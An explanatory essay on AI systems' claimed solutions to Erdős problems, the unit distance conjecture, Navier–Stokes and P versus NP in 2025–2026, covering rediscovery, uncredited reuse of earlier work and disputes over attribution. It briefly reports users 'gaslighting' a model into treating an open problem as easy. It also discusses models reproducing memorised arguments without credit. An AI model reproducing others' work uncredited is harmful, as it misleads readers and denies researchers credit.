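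Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant, often a trivial one. In a few cases the problem statement contained copying errors or omissions, but more often Aletheia had taken a technical term in the wrong sense. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but the team hadn't given this information to Aletheia. Adding it to the prompt would have taken almost no effort and would probably have prevented many of the misreadings. It is less clear whether Aletheia could then have solved the intended problems, since they were usually harder.

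A prompt can't correct every such mistake. Problem 75 asks for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, but in which every large finite part contains a large set of vertices with no edges between them. Aletheia applied a 2020 theorem to prove that such a graph exists. Outside experts then told the team that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ vertices. Bloom's site had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out this condition, though he included it in two other papers.

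### What the 13 answers were

Feng and colleagues sort the 13 answers into four categories. *Literature identification*, their term for retrieval, covers five problems (333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105) for which Aletheia pointed to an existing solution. *Independent rediscovery* covers four (397, 659, 935 and 1089) for which Aletheia gave a proof and people later found the result in earlier work. The other four answers appear to be new. Problems 652 and 1051 are *autonomous resolutions*. Problems 654 and 1040 are *partial solutions* because Aletheia answered only one part or version of the question.

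Aletheia's result on Problem 654 is an example of a partial solution. Given n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, Erdős asked whether some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed n = 4m points on the two coordinate axes, at plus or minus powers of 2 on the horizontal axis and plus or minus powers of 3 on the vertical axis. From a point on one axis, the 2m points on the other form mirror pairs at equal distances, so they give only m distances. The other points on its own axis add at most 2m − 1. Every point therefore has fewer than 3m different distances to the others, which is three quarters of n.

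A circle through four of the points would cross each axis twice. By the intersecting-chords theorem, a product of powers of 3 would then equal a product of powers of 2, which is impossible. The proof therefore answers the question on Bloom's site. But elsewhere Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, and the points in this proof all lie on two lines. Aletheia also tried that version, but its attempt was wrong.

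The team's experts judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises given what was already published. They thought the right specialist could easily have solved any of the problems except perhaps 1051. The solution to 1051 led to a more general result, in a paper that mathematicians wrote with substantial help from Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think.

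The four new solutions are 31% of the meaningful answers, 6% of the technically correct ones, 2% of the graded ones and 0.6% of the problems in the sweep. A company could truthfully have announced correct proofs for 63 problems listed as open, 13 problems resolved, or four solved. All 63 proofs might have passed a check in Lean. Without the other numbers, a reader couldn't tell that specialists had rejected most of the answers they saw, or how many hours that took. Jiang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report failed and excluded attempts along with the total.

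OpenAI's ten problems also came from a list of roughly 700. The small fraction matters less here because checking whether a cited paper answers a question usually takes much less time than refereeing a new proof.

### Problem 333 as a discovery and as a reference

Two groups worked on problem 333 in the same month, with opposite results. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who later joined Feng's team, and Liam Price were trying batches of Erdős problems on GPT-5.2. They had noticed that the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto describes their workaround as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which the two believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a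 language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

Aletheia had already identified the published solution in its December run. The case illustrates the risk of hiding that a problem is open, but it doesn't show that the disguise caused the mistake, because the two systems differed in much more than their prompts. Barreto, who had now been caught out twice, asked the site's users to search the literature more carefully.

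### Why the number of new solutions fell

At one stage Feng and colleagues counted nine new solutions. Further searches and private consultation with outside experts had reduced the count to five by the time they released the study in January 2026, and it fell to four within days. All of the reductions came from sorting out the literature, not from errors in the proofs.

Feng and colleagues found that checking whether a solution was new was the longest and hardest part of the work. A specialist can check a short proof just by reading it, but to check that it is new, someone has to search for a result that may use different terminology, be a special case of a larger theorem, or not mention Erdős at all. The team suspects that people had found even the four remaining solutions years ago and not thought them worth publishing. In their experience, human mathematicians rarely rediscover published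 results today. They think it happens so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because many of the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention when a person first found them.

The last reduction concerned problem 935. The *powerful part* of a whole number is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once, so the powerful part of 12 is 4. One question in the problem is whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can be more than any fixed multiple of n². Aletheia chose n so that n and n + 1 are equal to their own powerful parts and n + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime. For example, 9800 is 2³ · 5² · 7², 9801 is 99², and 9802 is 2 · 13² · 29, so the powerful part of their product is more than 13² × n². Larger examples of the same kind use larger primes, so the multiple has no limit.

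Wouter van Doorn, an active contributor to Bloom's site, recognised the construction. Van Doorn had posted it on November 20, 2025, on the page for problem 367, which contains an almost identical question. Anyone checking only the page for problem 935 would have missed it.

### Subconscious plagiarism

For each of the four rediscoveries, the team looked through the log of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had taken its proof directly from the earlier solution. Aletheia therefore probably didn't read that solution during the run, but it could still have reproduced something from its training data without the log showing it.

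The log contains what Aletheia read and wrote while working, but not what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters. A model that has absorbed a proof can write it out step by step, with false starts, so that it may look like a derivation. The model may also have learned the argument from lecture notes or a forum post, whose title someone searching the log for the original paper wouldn't recognise. A log in which the model opens the source is therefore good evidence of retrieval, but if the source is absent, the model could have either recalled the proof or worked it out afresh.

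Other evidence can help, and it supports different conclusions for different problems. For problem 935 it favours fresh reasoning. Aletheia could hardly have copied van Doorn's comment, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff, and the log shows no visit to the page. But it could well have learned the method elsewhere, since the main ingredient, the existence of infinitely many pairs of neighbouring powerful numbers, is standard, and Feng and colleagues rate the whole argument as a graduate exercise.

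Problem 1089 is the most suspicious case. The task is to find how many points in d-dimensional space guarantee at least n different distances between them, and how this number grows with d. For n = 3, a lower bound comes from the points with d + 1 coordinates, two equal to 1 and the rest 0. They fit into d dimensions because their coordinates add up to 2. There are d(d + 1)/2 of these points, with only two distances between them, √2 and 2, so more than d(d + 1)/2 points are needed. In 1983 Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton proved that a set with only two distances has at most (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 points. Both bounds grow like d²/2, and the same reasoning gives dⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! for larger n.

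Aletheia gave this argument and credited the 1983 theorem. But the two Bannais had already answered the question in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. The 1983 paper has the same title with "II" added. Aletheia's log mentions the 1983 paper many times but never shows Aletheia opening the 1981 one. Feng and colleagues call Aletheia's answer a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. Still, Aletheia could have reached the answer without the remark, because the rest of the argument is a well-known type of construction once a model has the 1983 bound.

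For problem 397, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation. The problem is about the numbers of ways to choose m things from 2m, which are 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. Write C(m) for the number belonging to m. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to get the same product from two lists of these numbers, with no number appearing twice. Aletheia found an infinite family, whose first member is

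C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49).

The ratio of neighbouring values is C(m)/C(m − 1) = 2(2m − 1)/m, so C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). The equation therefore reduces to 20 · 70 · 3.96 = 6 · 924, and both sides equal 5,544.

The solution to the nearly identical Chinese selection-test question had been on a public forum for more than a decade, so it could easily have been in a model's training data. But one forum user had called the question "too easy", so an independent solution is also plausible. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with the proof system Aristotle, later found the same counterexample as Aletheia. This agreement doesn't show whether the answer was memorised, because both models could have drawn on the same source or arrived at the same simple ratio independently.

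### Counting AI's solutions

After the October episode, Tao started a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to the Erdős problems. Using the wiki, Howlett reported in February 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding old papers. Howlett also wrote that in at least two cases a model had built an original proof for an unsolved problem with little human input. Feng and colleagues' list from about the same time includes only new results that language models had reached autonomously, with eight full solutions and two partial ones.

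The figures of 100, ten and two all cover the same few months. The 100 includes problems where a model gave any kind of help, the ten are those where a model working alone found a new proof, and the two are those where that proof was also original. A stricter rule would remove some of the ten. The solutions to problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 closely follow earlier human arguments, and the solution to 652 follows directly from published theorems. Problem 281 already had a published solution, but it stays on the list because the AI proof is different. Only problems 543 and 1051 and the two partial solutions avoid all of these objections.

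The totals on Bloom's site are even harder to interpret. At the end of October 2025, 685 problems were open and about 420 solved. In August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, 652 were open and 565 solved. The number of solved problems rose by about 145, but the number of open ones fell by only 33 because the list grew by about 112 problems. A problem can be added to the solved total because a model or a person proved it, someone found an old paper, or Bloom added it to the list with its solution. Even before the sweeps, from the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, and mathematicians had settled some of them years earlier.

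Later sweeps used stronger systems and different selections of problems. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per problem, the sweep would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success. The rate isn't directly comparable with Aletheia's 0.6%, because the team used only problems that already had a formal statement, which also removes some of the ambiguity that had misled Aletheia. It isn't comparable with the 2 out of 68 in Adamczewski and Bloom's main test either, because Bloom had picked especially hard problems for that test.

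Aletheia's numbers are a year old and are a poor guide to how many problems a current model could solve. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof for problem 1196 and the OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture were far beyond anything in the December sweep.

### What a failed search is worth

After the October sweep, Bloom, Tao and others began noting on the site when GPT-5 and other models had searched for a published solution to a problem and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call this a "soft certificate", but the term doesn't specify how strongly a failed search suggests that no solution has been published.

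Aletheia's results suggest that when a literature search finds no earlier solution, the chance that one exists anyway depends on how likely a published solution was to begin with. Nine of the 13 meaningful answers were already known. Suppose a careful search finds an existing solution 80% of the time, and that the other four answers really are new. The search would miss 1.8 of the nine known solutions on average, so 5.8 answers would appear new, and about 31% of those would be old. A second, equally good search would cut this to 8% if it were independent of the first. But if both searches use the same keywords, the second will mostly miss what the first missed.

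The 80% is an assumption, and the team did worse at first. Five of the nine solutions it had once counted as new failed further checks.

A literature search that finds no earlier solution is the weakest evidence of originality when the problem is easy. If a model can solve a problem in a page with standard tools, a mathematician may well have already done so in passing, perhaps as one case of a theorem about something else. If a famous problem had a published solution, many specialists would know of it, so a search that finds nothing mostly confirms what they could have said already.

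A search can also miss earlier work that lies outside the sources it covers. Jiang and colleagues discuss a tool called PriorProof, which checks whether a proof technique occurs in a dated collection of formal mathematics, and they warn that a technique's absence from that collection does not generally show that it is new. The organisers of First Proof had the same problem with their first batch of questions, even though they were asking about their own work and had tried the questions on language models beforehand. Soon after the questions came out, someone found a partial proof for the one contributed by Fields Medallist Martin Hairer. Hairer had overlooked it, although it was in an archived copy of his own website.

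## Disputes over whose ideas an AI proof contains

In the Erdős sweeps, an answer stopped counting as new when someone found it in an older paper. The bigger disputes of 2026 are harder to settle because nobody had proved the main results before. Mathematicians argued about where the methods came from and whether OpenAI had credited the people who developed them.

An idea can reach a model's proof through the training data, a search or the prompt. In these disputes, ideas can also arrive by rumour, when the people running the model hear that someone has solved a problem, or which method worked, and choose their problems, prompts and budget accordingly. Searches and prompts leave written records, but a rumour may leave only a few messages between colleagues, and outsiders can't look up what a model learned in training.

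### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows barely faster than n, so that for every δ > 0 it stays below n¹⁺ᵟ once n is large enough. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n¹⁺ᵟ unit distances for some fixed δ > 0, and the number theorist Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

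Erdős's own best construction uses the points with whole-number coordinates in a large square. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside the square has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. The prime factors of 65 are 5 and 13, and a number with more prime factors of the right kind gives more points at the same distance. Number theorists treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, a + bi. Erdős kept this number system fixed while using more and more primes.

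The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. A Gaussian integer takes two whole numbers to describe, and the proof uses a sequence of systems whose members take more and more whole numbers to describe. Each chosen prime splits into more factors as the sequence goes on, which gives more ways to form numbers of size exactly 1 and therefore more unit distances.

Most of the tools used in the AI proof already existed. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the crucial ideas to three groups of number theorists. Golod and Shafarevich showed how to get suitable infinite sequences of number systems. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna built such sequences in which infinitely many primes split, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used small splitting primes in a similar counting argument. The new step was to let the number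 system grow without limit in this problem.

Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, argues in the same paper that the proof shows original thinking. Shankar bases this on the model's written reasoning, most of which is an attempt to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, and when it reached the crucial one, it worked out the details methodically. Shankar concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out.

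Sawin's remarks in the paper support this. The natural way to extend Erdős's construction is to take more and more points from one other number system. Sawin calculates that this gives exactly Erdős's bound for any such system, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to move on to a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying systems of limited size. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the size grow, but this seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

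Other contributors were less impressed by the idea itself. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might start with looking for a counterexample, generalising Erdős's construction, and trying number systems of increasing size with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the list would be fairly short, though a hint to look for a counterexample is worth more when almost everyone believes the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a similar group of experts, working a month earlier, could have found a counterexample in about the time the contributors spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Gowers and Wood had both seen the answer when they made these estimates, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious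 once it is finished.

Shankar seems right about the choice of construction, which mathematicians who knew the problem well had missed or abandoned. The case for originality would be weaker if originality meant inventing new tools.

Wood also complains that the model's paper doesn't properly cite closely related work. When a human's paper omits such citations, readers assume that the author didn't know the earlier work and had the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that is, in Wood's words, "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of it. Victor Wang, another contributor, adds that the model's reasoning probably shows it using the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

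A hint in the prompt is unlikely, because OpenAI says it gave the model a whole collection of Erdős problems. This dispute is therefore about training data, or possibly search, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether the model could look things up. OpenAI published the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The people editing the write-up could have added the missing references.

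### Astra's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. The complaints about them in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* concern two of the ten and differ in kind. (The printed paper also contains an error, but the complaints about credit don't depend on it.)

The more serious complaint comes from Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University. It concerns a result that improves the best upper bound on how tightly equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. According to Scientific American, the proof depends on an argument that OpenAI's paper presents as its own, but that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator. Miller says the omission looks "completely systematic" and points to research misconduct. Specialists can check the overlap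 by comparing the two papers, but they can't tell from the papers whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

The other complaint concerns the first known *non-sofic* group. In a sofic group, permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of the group's multiplication table as accurately as one likes. For more than 25 years nobody knew of a group without this property. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, which employs Gábor Kun, explains how the proof builds on his work. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a certain group is sofic and takes finite graphs that approximate part of it. Kun had shown that such graphs break into *expanders*, which are sparse but very well connected. Kun and Andreas Thom had shown that a good approximation on a single expander forces a strong condition on any group that commutes with the part in question. Astra's argument adds a way to match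 the separate expanders and extract one good approximation from them. A copy of Thompson's group V then violates the condition, so the original group can't be sofic.

OpenAI's manuscript names both earlier theorems as its main inputs, according to the Rényi Institute. The problem was the announcement, which said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, points out in a footnote to a follow-up paper, *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026), that the two theorems date from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's sentence may be literally defensible, since neither theorem produced a non-sofic group, but most readers would take it to mean that the field had made no progress. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the company's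 publicity.

OpenAI reworded the announcement and planned small updates to the paper. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and met "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The current announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, argues that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that crediting an AI system's proof to human authors would misrepresent this. This position on authorship is reasonable, but it doesn't address Miller's complaint about a missing citation.

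Reviewers had a milder reservation about the new lower bounds for computing the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that the reviewers thought the proofs very likely correct but wanted a clearer account of what was new. The general techniques, including one due to Walter Baur and Volker Strassen, were well established, but the constructions that make them work for the permanent seem to be new.

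The complaints so far concern published work that the model could have learned in training or found by searching, but Thom's question is about private work. In posts summarised in Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom says that Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on extensions of the results with Kun. Thom asked OpenAI whether these chats had entered the training data, and whether the system could reach them while it worked on the proof. OpenAI's Mark Sellke replied in one line that this hadn't happened. Thom thinks the reply addressed only direct access and was therefore misleading. Thom didn't turn off the setting that allows training on chats until June 29, after much of the work was done.

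Thom was surprised that Astra took this approach, since most researchers favoured methods based on quantum games. This is weak evidence by itself, because the papers by Kun and Thom were public. More strikingly, the chats dealt with the problem of matching expanders, the step that the Rényi Institute describes as new. But Notebookcheck doesn't report that Thom and the colleague had solved it, so the chats may have contained little more than the right question to ask. Thom doesn't claim to have proof and wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

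OpenAI released a "narration" of the model's thinking for each of the ten results. According to Willison (2026), the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" in each one, using reasoning that OpenAI hasn't published. The model wrote the narrations afterwards, so they can't show when Miller's argument or the expander matching first came up.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The official description gives four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. A and B rule out blowup, while C and D assert that it can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D, together with a Lean version.

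The approach goes back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid. They combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force, into a cascade that blows up, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the combined force was rough.

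Infinite sums often behave like this. Each of the waves cos x, ½ cos 2x, ¼ cos 4x and so on is smooth, but their sum is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. If the heights shrink much faster, the sum is smooth. For fluids, the remaining task was to find a cascade that blows up while its total force stays smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on this privately with several AI models, including OpenAI's. On August 15 they reached a blowup result for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They released it on September 7, the night before OpenAI's announcement and earlier than planned.

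Buckmaster says that news of the pair's progress reached OpenAI, whose model then solved the full problem by the same route. Live Science quotes Buckmaster as calling the word "forced" "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else was working that way. Buckmaster says that the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether its model had trained on those sessions. Buckmaster says this is not an accusation, and admits not knowing whether OpenAI used the data.

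OpenAI agrees that a rumour started its effort. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set their new model to work on all the open ones. They gave statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and C and D to others. About 100 agents first showed that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, put the Euler proof in their prompts, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. It had the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

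OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. Sébastien Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The same article reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one.

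The word "forced" is weaker evidence of a leak than Buckmaster suggests, because statements C and D are in the official problem description and OpenAI says it tried all four statements. The similar method is stronger evidence, but OpenAI's agents could have found it in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, since they could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine concludes that both teams relied heavily on the two mathematicians' work, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, calls the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

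The main questions are what the rumour contained and whether it shaped the prompts. Even a report of success without mathematical details is valuable. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million and a company gives it a 2% chance of success. The company would expect to spend $250 million per success and would probably not try. If a rumour raises its estimate to 20%, the expected cost per success falls to $25 million, even though the company has learned no mathematics. The rumour in this case was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes, but it still led OpenAI to start.

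A rumour that named the method would have helped more. The staff decided which problem to concentrate on and had Codex select ideas to pass between groups, so they could have used such a hint at several points, perhaps without meaning to. OpenAI says its own Euler result led to the move to Navier–Stokes. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the published account doesn't include the prompts.

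Memorisation is a smaller part of the dispute. In its account, OpenAI concedes that it cannot rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, however, the company says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system, including through training. Those two months cover the breakthrough of August 15 but not the pair's earlier drafts. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that there is no proof that the model trained on the pair's private work.

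### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers from a model it hadn't released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's mathematical advisers as calling this "the beginning, not the completion". Almost all of the results came from a simple prompt, so the ideas must have come mainly from training, searching or the model's own reasoning.

The mathematician Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335 used Sauer's favourite trick, which replaces a *manifold* (a space that looks flat close up) with a related object from ergodic theory. Sauer had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Both papers also turned up in the solutions, although Sauer says the two problems "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned,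 called the solutions deeply creative and made no complaint about credit.

Sauer had developed the technique and so could identify the source, but most papers won't reach the right reader so quickly. At the rate of First Proof's second batch, 722 papers would need about 555 referees. *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026), which simplifies and extends OpenAI's solution to problem 252, credits Ian Agol with pointing out that earlier work by Zeev Dvir was relevant to the crucial step. A careful author would want to cite Dvir, though this doesn't show that the model took the step from Dvir's work.

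Henry Wilton, another contributor to the collection, objects that OpenAI hasn't said how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. Wilton also thinks it is unjust that a company's valuable models learned to reason from papers that mathematicians made available for free. Citing those papers wouldn't remedy this, because the complaint is about who profits from the work.

### Recombination and credit

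Many mathematicians don't mind that a model's proof combines known methods, since most human proofs do the same. Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. The hard part is knowing which of thousands of tools fit a problem and persisting when the attempt looks hopeless. Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the unit distance counterexample: serious time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number systems, and enough class field theory to finish. Few people, if any, had all four. A Mathematical Association of America column says that a graduate student who had produced the same proof would now be a celebrity.

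This argument works as a defence of novelty. Alon writes that many excellent researchers had tried the unit distance problem and failed, so the combination can't have been obvious. The argument is much weaker when one earlier source already contains the whole proof, as with the clique-avoiding codes. It also doesn't justify leaving out citations, since human mathematicians have to give them too.

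The opposing view is that using other people's ideas without credit is misconduct, whoever does it. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI now takes full part in high-level research and "should be held to the same academic standards that we are". Citations help readers check a proof and find related methods, and mathematicians' careers depend on them. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI by mathematicians endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, lists missing attribution as one of five threats to the field, according to Leiden University (2026). Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped organise the workshop behind it, gave the unit distance result as an example in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

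The standard is right, but "misconduct" usually implies that someone acted knowingly or recklessly. A mathematician who unknowingly repeats an old argument has made an honest mistake and should add the reference after learning of it. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model recalled an argument or worked it out again, so it makes more sense to judge the people who publish the proof by how hard they looked for earlier work and how they responded to corrections.

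The non-sofic manuscript credited Kun and Thom, so OpenAI's fault was a misleading announcement, which it corrected. If Scientific American's account is accurate, omitting Miller's paper was a failure of attribution. The omission is harder to excuse because Wood had raised the same problem about the unit distance paper less than three months earlier. Whether it was reckless depends on what literature search OpenAI's staff did. The Navier–Stokes work clearly builds on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but the charge that OpenAI used Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work remains unproven.

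### What disclosure could settle

Publishing the full prompts with their dates would help most in the Navier–Stokes dispute. If a person or Codex described a cascade of layers in a message before any agent had proposed one, the idea came through the prompt. If an agent mentioned it first, that would count strongly against the suspicion. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, so the records exist. Publishing them would also let mathematicians outside the dispute judge.

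Search records would show whether the agents opened Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and how recent their stored copy of the internet was. For the sphere-packing result, they might show that Astra had read Miller's 2016 paper. But even if the paper didn't appear in the records, Astra could have learned the argument in training. Complete reasoning logs couldn't rule this out either, although they would be much better evidence than narrations written afterwards.

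Answering Thom's question requires access to the training data. OpenAI has said that de-identified user data may help improve its models, and Cox reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts for this purpose. Thom replies that de-identifying a chat removes the name but not the mathematical idea, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026). The public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, which EU law required OpenAI to publish, is far too general to help, describing one group of private datasets only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

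With Thom's consent, an independent auditor could search the training data for the chats. If the search also covered paraphrases and any material OpenAI had derived from the chats, finding nothing would largely settle the dispute. A match would show that the model had been trained on the chats, but not that they had helped. To test whether they had, OpenAI could give the problem many times to an earlier version of the model, trained before the chats took place. If that version also found the expander matching, the chats weren't necessary. Failure wouldn't prove that the chats had helped, because the newer model might just be more capable.

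Model logs don't show what OpenAI's staff had heard by September 1. Staff messages from that week might, but a hint in conversation would leave no record. The Next Web points out that researchers currently have to take a company's word that its tools are safe to use for unpublished work. Researchers can reduce the risk by turning off training on their chats before they start, or by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but a colleague could still mention the result.

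## AI-assisted proofs claimed for P versus NP and other major problems

Claimed proofs of P ≠ NP usually fail because the argument doesn't establish the theorem, whereas the disputes over credit in 2026 were mostly about correct proofs. People have been asking language models to prove P ≠ NP since at least 2023, and P versus NP is still open.

### GPT-4's 97-turn argument

The best-documented attempt dates from September 2023, when Dong, Dong and colleagues published *Large Language Model for Science*. The paper presents a conversation in which GPT-4 concluded after 97 turns that P ≠ NP. Using a method they call Socratic reasoning, they gave GPT-4 five expert roles, such as a mathematician skilled in probability theory, and prompted it to deduce something, restate the problem, split it into subproblems, check an answer or combine earlier answers. The first 14 turns produced an outline, and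 the other 83 filled in the details.

The researchers described this as a pilot study of how language models can "augment and accelerate" research, with GPT-4 as a collaborator. But they also wrote that GPT-4 had reasoned rigorously, and that models can discover "novel insights". They chose an open problem partly because the model couldn't have memorised a solution. The prompts could still supply ideas, though, and the transcript shows that much of the argument came from them.

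The researchers first ask GPT-4 about the philosophical problem behind P versus NP because, according to a margin note, a direct question might lead it to retrieve related work. By turn 3 they are telling it that they want to prove P ≠ NP by contradiction. They then steer the conversation by choosing from three of GPT-4's lists, taking one of 240 possible routes. They pick constraint satisfaction, the last of ten problems related to satisfiability. From six ways to show that such problems are hard, they pick phase transitions, in which random problems change abruptly from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable as the number of constraints grows. They pick symmetry from four ways to build harder examples.

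At turn 11 the researchers ask whether symmetry means something like fixed points. GPT-4 replies that it could include them, and the researchers make fixed points part of the plan in their next prompt. At turn 15 GPT-4 lists five sources of hard examples. One is Model RB, a method for generating random problems, which Ke Xu, a co-author of the study, had introduced with Wei Li in 2000. GPT-4 describes it wrongly, so the researchers paste in the correct definition and spend the next eight turns having GPT-4 modify it. After a question that hints at the idea, GPT-4 proposes deriving every constraint from a single symmetric pattern. The researchers suggest shuffling the values of all but one of the variables in each constraint. The result closely matches the version of Model RB that Xu and Guangyan Zhou, another co-author of the study, use in their own paper.

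GPT-4's first attempt at the decisive step was weak. The argument at turn 13 starts from the assumption that a fast algorithm exists and the fact that small changes near a phase transition can flip the answer. It concludes that there is a contradiction because the algorithm "will face difficulty", but difficulty doesn't contradict the algorithm's existence. Random 2-SAT, the version of satisfiability with two letters in each bracket, has the same kind of abrupt transition and a well-known fast algorithm. GPT-4's reply at turn 14 included a warning that a rigorous proof would take much more work.

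The self-checking was unlikely to fix this. GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so the researchers chose which earlier answers, or parts of answers, to include in each prompt. When they asked it to "check and refine any possible mistakes", they gave the same model the passages they had picked as most valuable. Such a check may catch an error in a definition, but probably not a faulty premise that all the selected passages share.

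### What the agreement with Xu and Zhou is worth

Dong and colleagues stress that GPT-4's conclusion agrees with that of Xu and Zhou, who had posted the first draft of *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search* (2023) in February, seven months earlier. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two proofs had been reached independently, but Xu and Zhou were two of the GPT-4 study's seven authors, and the prompts contained their model and the idea of a fixed point. Slashdot's *Can Generative AI Solve Computer Science's Greatest Unsolved Problem?*, which summarises a ZDNet report, describes the method as "spoon-feeding" GPT-4 the arguments of a prior paper, which is a fair description of the turns on Model RB.

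The model's conclusion that P ≠ NP adds almost nothing to the case for Xu and Zhou's proof either. Most researchers already believe this, and a model trained on their writing will tend to agree.

### The gap in the proof

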